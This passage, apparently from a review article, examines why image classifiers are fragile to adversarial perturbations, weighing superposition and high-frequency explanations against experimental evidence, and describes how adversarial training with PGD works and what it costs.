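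Changing sparsity also changes the data, which could confound the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because an attacker has fewer open ReLUs to exploit when fewer features are active. They also changed superposition without changing the data, by adversarially training models on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, this reduced the number of features per dimension. In the models they examined closely, the average overlap was about half that of the ordinary model. The robust models were often harder to fool than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

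Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of model to find out which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. This connects superposition with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the result is unsurprising given the design. At a sparsity of 0.9, the perturbation is more than four times as long as the largest value a non-robust feature can take, so the attack can overwhelm any of them.

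### Sparse autoencoders on trained networks

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. If many overlapping features are active at once, the reconstruction should be less accurate. Reconstruction error is therefore an indirect measure of superposition.

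Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that had been trained either normally or adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders used the same number of directions, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but robust networks might instead concentrate their variation in fewer directions. This would make their activations easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

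They also counted how many dictionary features were active for ordinary and perturbed images:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The rise from about 126 to 351 at the last stage is what one would expect if PGD works by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder may need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activations. Gorton and Lewis do not report results for random noise of the same size, which would have been a useful control. The one-step attack barely changed the count at the last stage, which they attribute to the attack being weaker than PGD.

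Other studies have found lower reconstruction error in more robust networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a further fall when adversarial training also uses diffusion models, which generate images. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) perturbed the internal representation of each word in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Adversarial training reduced the loss added by these perturbations by 78%. Reconstruction error fell by only 2.65%, although 26% fewer dictionary features were active on a task that involved identifying which of two named people a sentence refers to. Such a small fall in reconstruction error is weak evidence that reduced superposition produced the large gain in robustness.

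The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculated each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F equals the number of features if all are equally active, and is smaller if a few dominate. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this measure, but it sometimes raised it. On tasks with two classes, F rose by up to a factor of two. On tasks with ten classes, F fell by up to 60%, although it rose in wide networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose by up to a factor of four in late layers.

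Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as they become robust, while those short of capacity drop them. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's thousand classes require more of a ResNet-18's capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the two teams measured different things, and the feature counts depend on the autoencoder's size and settings. The results still show that a network can become more robust while this measure of superposition increases.

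### Predicting the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied a network's final layer, where the features do not have to be discovered. The score for class c is w_c·h, so the weight vector w_c is the feature direction for that class. When there are more classes than dimensions, these directions must overlap.

They began with an artificial task in which each input holds evidence for k classes and the right answer is the class with the largest total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and computes the scores from h. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the right answer after each attack and discard any perturbation that had changed it.

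To move an input from class s to class t, the attacker must increase the difference between their scores. A perturbation δ increases it by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ

For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence.

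Suppose two classes have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network reads the evidence for each class along the same direction in which it stores it. If a third class has the direction (1, 1)/√2, an attack that shifts evidence from the first class to the second does not change the evidence for the third, because the two overlaps cancel. If the third class has the direction (1, −1)/√2 instead, the same attack reduces its evidence by √2 for every unit shifted from the first class to the second. The layer has two dimensions in both cases, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine the best attack.

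Perturbations found by PGD closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. However, PGD and the formula should nearly agree with or without superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network and PGD follows gradients.

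Changing the amount of compression is a stronger test. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the right one. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steeply:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
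| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Extra classes also make the task harder, but this cannot explain the whole fall, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

The same model offers an explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When classes were paired so that their evidence appeared together, 33% transferred. When every class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation compute the same scores, so perturbations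 must transfer between them. The new finding is that correlations in the data can lead separate training runs to the same arrangement.

### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the final scores. For each successful attack they compared two lists. One held the overlap of each class direction with w_t − w_s, and the other held the effect of the pixel perturbation on each class's score. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255:

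| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In networks with a tight bottleneck, overlaps in the final layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of other classes. A perturbation that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse. The pattern was similar on three other datasets, though weaker on those with 100 or 200 classes.

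However, the last column shows that accuracy under attack barely changed as the bottleneck widened, even though average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that fragility is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. The figures are equally strong evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause of fragility, but overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, since widening the bottleneck does not remove it.

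They also trained transformers without a bottleneck and varied weight decay, the penalty on squared weights. With stronger weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So ordinary training settings can produce the same side effects as a deliberate bottleneck.

### Cause and correlation

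The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from small artificial models, where researchers can set sparsity or layer width and measure how robustness changes. In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis varied robustness and measured superposition indirectly. That experiment can show that adversarial training changes how a network stores features, but not that the change makes the network robust. No one can yet vary superposition in a large network without changing anything else. Widening a layer, for example, also increases the network's capacity.

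Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute, but take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main one. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. It clearly isn't necessary, because Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s was also fragile, even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

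Interference also does not easily explain why a network can learn to classify real photographs from perturbed, wrongly labelled ones. If a perturbation activates features related to "frog" only because of an accidental overlap in one network, a second network should learn nothing about frogs from it. Nakkiran's perturbations look more like pure interference, because they fooled one network but did not transfer to others or teach a new network anything useful. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering combinations contain useful information, but they do not test this. According to Ilyas and colleagues, how fragile a feature is depends on how easily a small change to the image can reverse it, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps.

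### Noise-like patterns and the cost of robustness

If attacks exploit interference, a perturbation for "cat" need not contain anything that looks like a cat. It is a sum of many faint patterns, each slightly activating a different feature, and these features may have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat". Gorton and Lewis argue that this is why perturbations look like noise. This explains the lack of recognisable content, but the patterns need not be fine-grained, since the overlapping features could respond to coarse shapes as easily as to fine detail.

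If this view is right, robustness also uses up capacity. Superposition lets a layer of 500 units store many more than 500 features. If a network must keep the features' directions nearly at right angles to withstand attacks, it can store only about 500 and loses the rest, some of which would have helped it classify ordinary images. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition completely only by training on perturbations 80% as long as the input.

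Tsipras and colleagues also predicted a loss of clean accuracy, but for a different reason. In their toy problem, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, so no network of any size can avoid it. If superposition is the cause, a wider network should be able to keep the useful features and separate their directions, so the loss of accuracy should shrink as width increases.

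## Whether high frequency is the cause or a symptom

None of the four explanations requires harmful perturbations to be fine-grained. The evidence also fits poorly with many researchers' belief that these perturbations are fine-grained and that networks are fragile because they rely on fine detail that people ignore. This belief predicts that an attacker who cannot change the fine detail will usually fail, and that a network that has learned not to use it will be robust. Both predictions are often wrong, especially on images larger than those in CIFAR-10.

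### The case for high frequency

Wang and colleagues showed that networks use fine detail because it helps to predict the label. People barely see this detail, so an attacker can change it without anyone noticing. *The Shape of Events* (2026) presents it as established that convolutional networks in general use high-frequency texture as a key cue, and that this makes them vulnerable to the one-step attack and PGD.

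Filtering experiments support the idea. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, then passed the original and perturbed images through low-pass filters of increasing width. When only the lowest frequencies remained, the networks were about equally accurate on both sets, so that part of the perturbation did almost no harm. As the filters let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the original images rose to its normal level, while accuracy on the perturbed images peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and under three other attacks, including AutoAttack.

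Filtering also removes information that the network needs, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test that swapped frequency bands between each original image and its perturbed version. An ordinary ResNet-18 lost most of its accuracy when the middle and high frequencies came from the perturbed image. They ran this second test only on CIFAR-10.

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) compares perturbations with the fine detail already in an image. It extracts that detail with a Laplacian filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated patterns would typically be about 0.003 in absolute value. The paper instead reports that perturbations are closely related to the image's fine detail and tend to oppose it. It proposes sharpening images in advance to make them harder to attack. However, the filter also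 responds strongly to the outlines of objects, which people use for recognition too.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for the same weakness in unaltered photographs. It takes images on which an ordinary and an adversarially trained network behave differently, and transplants their high frequencies onto other images to test whether the fine detail alone causes problems. It concludes that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on high-frequency patterns.

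### Why perturbations look high-frequency

Some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. A perturbation with no preference for any frequency, such as random noise, would have about 80% of its energy above half the highest frequency that a row of pixels can represent. A researcher has to find a larger share than this to show that a network is especially sensitive to fine detail.

The attack itself also adds high frequencies. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget takes the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. About 19% of a square wave's energy lies at three or more times the original frequency, so the perturbation will contain some fine detail even if the network responds only to coarse patterns.

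Comparisons with natural images can also mislead. Chen and colleagues divided the strength of each frequency in perturbed images by its strength in the originals, and found that the relative differences were largest at the high end. But photographs have so little energy at high frequencies that a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would produce a similar result.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, trace the popular belief that adversarial noise is high-frequency partly to an assumption that any change people cannot see must be high-frequency. Early defences that blurred or JPEG-compressed images seemed to confirm the belief, but most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. They add that filtering cannot fairly compare the two ends of the spectrum, because removing high frequencies leaves a recognisable picture, while removing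 low frequencies destroys much of the information about the label.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's highest score. They computed the gradient of that score with respect to the perturbation and split it into cosine waves with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). They grouped frequencies by the 64 waves that JPEG uses for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and called the lower half "low". In a 224-pixel image, this half includes everything up to 56 cycles per image, so their "low" covers much of what others call middle frequencies.

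An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 responded mostly to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted its response towards low ones. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary networks already responded most to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the response further. The datasets still differed when the researchers used VGG-16, a different convolutional design, or switched to an ℓ2 budget. After repeating the measurement on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet pictures, they concluded that the dataset, not the image size, caused the difference.

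A further test restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On the two larger datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies but didn't change which ones were most harmful.

One reason may be that CIFAR-10 networks need little coarse information. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy on normal images fell by only about 2% for CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for Tiny-ImageNet and 35% for ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect on the Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet networks.

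Changing the perturbations used in adversarial training gave a similar contrast between datasets. A weight λ set the share of each training perturbation that came from low frequencies, with the rest from high frequencies. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ increased robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy, although robust accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply, because the training neglected the high frequencies that matter on that dataset. Protecting fine detail is therefore important for CIFAR-10, but it does not improve robustness in general.

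*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* supports the contrast with evidence from more recent networks. Perturbations for an ordinary ImageNet network were less concentrated at high frequencies than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and had a strong middle-frequency component. However, the ImageNet network was a vision transformer, so its design may account for part of the difference.

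### Attacks without fine detail

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested directly whether an attacker needs high frequencies. They attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a method that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and allowed it to use only the lowest-frequency waves of the DCT. The lengths below follow from their average squared errors:

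| Highest frequency along each axis | Values the attacker can set | Typical ℓ2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 cycles per image (no restriction) | 150,528 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 14 cycles per image | 2,352 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 7 cycles per image | 588 | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 3.5 cycles per image | 147 | 4.8 | 56.0% |

When the attack could use only the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the waves, it still succeeded on every image, and the perturbation was 1.6 times as long. If the network were equally sensitive to every wave and responded in proportion to the size of the change, the perturbation would have to be 8 times as long. By the same rough calculation, about 40% of the network's squared sensitivity lies in those low-frequency waves. An ordinary ImageNet network is therefore much more sensitive to an average coarse wave than to an average fine one.

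Low frequencies also help attackers who see only a network's answers and must search by trial and error. Guo and colleagues modified one such attack to try only low-frequency patterns, and the median number of queries it needed fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The original attack made no progress against a network that compressed its inputs with JPEG or stored colours less precisely, but the low-frequency version beat both defences. The early success of JPEG defences may therefore be better evidence about the attacks of the time than about the source of the vulnerability.

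The search could be faster because the search space is smaller, whatever its frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, controlled for this by comparing attacks restricted to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low-frequency attacks did best of the four in every comparison, including against an ordinary ImageNet network. An unrestricted attack was more effective still against that network, so low frequencies were the most useful but not the only useful ones.

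Their other targets were the top defences from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned or transformed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The low-frequency attack usually beat the unrestricted one against these defences, and the defended networks were almost as vulnerable to it as undefended ones. The winning defence, a trained noise remover, added no protection to the network behind it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these defences had worked only because they were built on the assumption that perturbations would be high-frequency.

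At the competition's budget of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations, though they would still recognise the objects. A defender of the high-frequency explanation could therefore object that these attacks fail the requirement of being hard to notice. That objection does not apply to the much smaller perturbations in the table above, which Guo and colleagues describe as imperceptible.

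Restricting attacks to low frequencies gave no advantage on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Unrestricted attacks succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 37.0% for attacks limited to waves of up to 4 cycles per image. The network misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images. Sharma and colleagues attributed the result to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, but Maiya and colleagues' results with shrunken ImageNet pictures suggest that image content matters too.

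### Transformers and vision-language models

The frequencies that do most harm also depend on the network's design. When Chen and colleagues repeated their filtering test on three vision transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on perturbed images than on originals when only low frequencies remained. Low and middle frequencies harmed transformers most, while middle and high frequencies harmed convolutional networks most. Ortega Caro and colleagues likewise found lower-frequency perturbations for transformers. In the band-exchange test on ResNet-18, adversarial training similarly shifted the harmful frequencies from middle and high to low and middle.

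Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. But they computed the perturbations before adding the filter, so the attack could not adapt to it. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for perturbations among the frequencies it lets through.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are vulnerable at both ends of the spectrum. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran PGD at 8/255 on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this kind, using 400 multiple-choice questions:

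| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The difference between the two rates is not explained, but neither rate varies much between frequency bands. The comparison might miss a difference between bands, because the budget is large and the flip rates are close to 100%. Random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. These results show that attacks on this model do not need fine detail, but one band might still work better than another under a smaller budget.

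### Networks guided by brain recordings

Most of these studies measure which frequencies a fragile network responds to. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) also changed which frequencies networks rely on, to test whether this made them more robust.

They began with networks from their earlier work on neural guidance. During training, each network learned to classify images while matching its last internal layer to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Each network's scans came from one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Guidance from later regions made networks more robust than guidance from earlier ones. Networks guided by random signals, or by scans paired with the wrong images, did not show these gains, so the benefit depended on information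 about how the brain responds to each image.

One possible explanation was that guidance taught the networks to use the same frequencies as people. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ajay Subramanian and colleagues, who found that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow "human channel" of 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise severely impaired recognition inside this band but had little effect outside it. Networks used a wider range, and those that concentrated more on the human channel were more robust.

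To measure each network's reliance on different frequencies, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD at 4/255, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and calculated how their energy was distributed. They then compared each network with one trained without guidance. Across ten networks, they calculated the rank correlation (ρ) between the change in a band's share of the energy and the gain in robustness. It is 1 if the two put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite:

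| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The results were similar with other attack budgets, an ℓ2 norm and the one-step attack. The correlation for the human channel is almost perfect, and the correlation for the highest band fits the popular belief that relying on high frequencies makes networks fragile. But the bands are not independent evidence, because their shares must add up to 100%, so a network that relies more on one band must rely less on others. The networks also differed in everything else that brain guidance had changed.

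### Training on phase-scrambled images

Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to favour particular frequencies, without any brain data. Their method, phase scrambling, randomly shifts the positions, or phases, of chosen waves. An edge appears where many waves line up, so this destroys shapes and outlines even though every wave keeps its strength. For a wave with original phase φ and random phase φᵣ, the new phase is

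φ′ = angle of [ M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ) ]

The mask M is 1 for frequencies to preserve, 0 for those to scramble fully, and between 0 and 1 near the edges of the chosen band. Scrambling leaves the other frequencies in the image but makes them misleading, so training puts more pressure on the network to ignore them than it would if they were filtered out.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes. In the main experiments, the researchers scrambled either 30% or 50% of the training images and left the test images unaltered. They trained five networks for each setting and measured accuracy under PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

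| Frequencies left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, especially with 50% of images altered |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies and part of the human channel | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
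| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 | Lower still |

Training networks to use the human channel made them less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. The training did make them rely more on that channel, since their perturbations had more energy in that band. Combining the human channel with low frequencies did not improve robustness either, although it brought the networks' frequency profile closer to that of the brain-guided ones. Disrupting the human channel also reduced robustness, so its information has some value, but disrupting the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

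The low-frequency results are the most direct evidence on whether fine detail causes fragility. These networks had learned from images whose fine detail was often meaningless, yet they gained little robustness. Even that gain is uncertain, because the paper's results section describes their robustness as similar to or slightly better than normal, while its methods section describes it as similar or lower.

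For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues also trained low-frequency networks with the same recipe as the brain-guided ones. One, trained to use frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, shifted its reliance toward low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks did but was no more robust than any of them. Another, trained with a mixture of low-frequency masks, shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as a guided network whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed. If that reliance were the main reason for the guided networks' robustness, the larger shifts should have produced larger gains.

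Earlier studies reported that training on blurred images or adding a blurring layer to the network improved robustness. Shao and colleagues found no gain when they filtered the training images instead of scrambling them, and filtering was a less precise way to change which frequencies the networks relied on. A blurring layer can also make a network look more robust than it is by corrupting the gradient the attacker uses.

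Their explanation is that brain guidance changes how a network organises its internal representations, and the shift in frequency is a side effect. The guided networks separated images of different classes more clearly, and in earlier work, copying only the coarse geometry of the brain's responses reproduced much of the benefit. By contrast, most of the frequency-trained networks were no more brain-like than ordinary ones.

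The experiment has limits. At least half of the training images in the main tests still contained normal fine detail, and phase scrambling preserves the strength of each wave, which can reveal some texture. The networks were small, and the robustness tests used PGD rather than AutoAttack. A network whose individual units are restricted to certain frequencies, as in the brain, might also behave differently from one that learns its preferences from altered images.

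### Separating cause from symptom

A frequency spectrum shows how a network's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies, but not how sensitive the network is overall. If a network became half as sensitive at every frequency, it would be more robust, but its adversarial perturbations could have exactly the same spectrum. Conversely, Ortega Caro and colleagues changed the spectrum by changing the network's design, but PGD still fooled the network on nearly every image. Frequency analysis can help to find gaps in a defence, as it did for the 2017 competition, and show which signals a particular network uses, but it cannot explain why small changes to those signals have such large effects.

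High frequencies contribute to the vulnerability of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, because many of the faint signals these networks use are high-frequency. In ImageNet networks and transformers, much of the vulnerability lies at other frequencies. The evidence best supports the view that fragile signals are often high-frequency, but that high frequency is not a general cause of fragility.

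An experiment could test whether high frequency is a cause or a symptom by varying a signal's frequency while keeping its strength fixed. This could be a stricter version of the experiment in which Ortega Caro and colleagues hid a pattern in each class. It would use artificial images with equal background energy in every band. The patterns would be equally reliable and equally far apart in ℓ2 distance, so that changing one class's pattern into another's would take an equally large change at any frequency. Researchers would train the same network design on patterns at different frequencies, then attack each network without restricting the attack's frequency. If networks that learned high-frequency patterns were more fragile, frequency itself would be a cause, at least for that design. If fragility depended only on the strength of the patterns, high frequency would be a symptom, because weak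 signals happen to lie there.

A matching test on photographs would change robustness while holding frequency fixed. Researchers could add a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the spectrum of successful perturbations the same as an ordinary network's. If the network still became robust, adversarial training must work by some means other than reducing the network's reliance on high frequencies.

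## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation within a known size limit during training and teaches the network the right answer for it. Its proponents argue that this is the direct remedy if such perturbations cause the harm, and it doesn't require knowing why networks are fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations in 2014. Every competitive model on RobustBench now uses some form of the method, though it takes a lot of computation and usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images.

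### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the most harmful perturbation for each image, while the trainer solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep the loss low despite those perturbations. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

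The formulation appealed to researchers because it covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so none of them can change the predicted class.

That guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD finds only an approximation. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. Later tests largely supported this for their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 45.8% under their strongest attack, and RobustBench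 lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of PGD. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and choose a random starting point within the budget for each.
2. Run PGD from there, moving every colour value by 2/255 at each of the seven steps.
3. Compute the loss on the final images, using the original correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
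4. Discard the perturbations, because the adjusted network has slightly different weaknesses.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies treating it as fixed when the functions are smooth. At the worst perturbation, the loss is already as high as the budget allows, so a slight shift in the perturbation has a negligible effect on it. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD only approximates the worst case. Even so, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

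A linear classifier shows what the objective rewards. With labels of +1 and −1, the worst perturbation lowers the correct score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the inner maximum has a formula:

log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

The worst-case perturbation now reduces the classifier's margin by ε for each unit of weight on an input. If the inputs vary independently within each class, putting weight on an input helps only if its class averages are further than ε from zero. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the faint inputs' class averages are within ε of zero, so adversarial training would drop all 10,000 of them and keep the one reliable input. Accuracy under attack would rise from almost zero to 95%, and clean accuracy would fall by about five points.

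### The cost of the inner steps

An ordinary training step needs one gradient calculation per image. Each inner step adds another, so training takes about eight times as much computation with seven inner steps and about eleven times as much with ten, which is common in recent work. The inner steps cannot run in parallel because each starts from the result of the previous one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by using small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and stronger attacks for a short period. On ImageNet, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75%, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on clean images and by 2.0 points under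 PGD.

In the first stage, one inner step gave the same final accuracy under PGD as three (52.5%) with half the computation. In the second stage, using one inner step instead of three lowered the final accuracy to 50.6%. The network therefore seems to need strong perturbations mainly near the end of training.

### False success with weak attacks

Training on one-step perturbations throughout takes much less computation, but it can produce a network that only appears robust. When Mądry and colleagues tried it with large budgets, the networks resisted the one-step attack but had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. A one-step attack tests a single point at the edge of the budget for each image, so a network can learn to handle that point and remain vulnerable elsewhere. The attack also uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to read the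 label from the perturbation's pattern, a problem called label leaking.

Testing only with the same weak attack hides the failure. Mądry and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.7 of the brightness range. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly 70% of the time.

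With smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear around each image, and a one-step attack finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. This may be why a single step worked reasonably well for Wang, Li and colleagues, whose budget was 4/255. Improved one-step methods can also work at 8/255. RobustBench lists two fast training methods from 2020 with robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93%, almost the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' network. The two methods have lower clean accuracies (83.34% and 79.84%, compared with 87.14%), but both used a smaller network.

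### Changes inside the network

Adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) compared small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the filters in the first layer were smoother. The ratio of the uniform part of the first layer's output to the part that varies across the image began at about 1 and rose to 2.03 with ordinary training and 6.36 with adversarial training. This measure is crude because it treats both broad shapes and fine texture as variation.

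Their filtering test, which is easier to interpret, deleted all waves above 8 cycles per image in either direction. This lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.2%, whereas Jo and Bengio's ordinary network lost 18 points under a milder filter that kept waves of up to 11 cycles. Huang and colleagues conclude that the focus on low frequencies makes the network robust, but Shao and colleagues' experiments with phase-scrambled images are evidence against this. The linear formula suggests a simpler explanation. Fine detail in photographs is weak, so much of it falls below the threshold set by ε, and training makes the network ignore that part.

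Adversarial training also changes the network's gradients. In an ordinary network, the gradient with respect to the image looks like noise when plotted. Tsipras and colleagues found that after adversarial training it tends to follow the edges and other visible features of the object. If an attacker follows these gradients and is allowed to make large changes, the image often begins to look like the target class. Other researchers have used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that influence people's judgements and the responses of neurons in monkeys.

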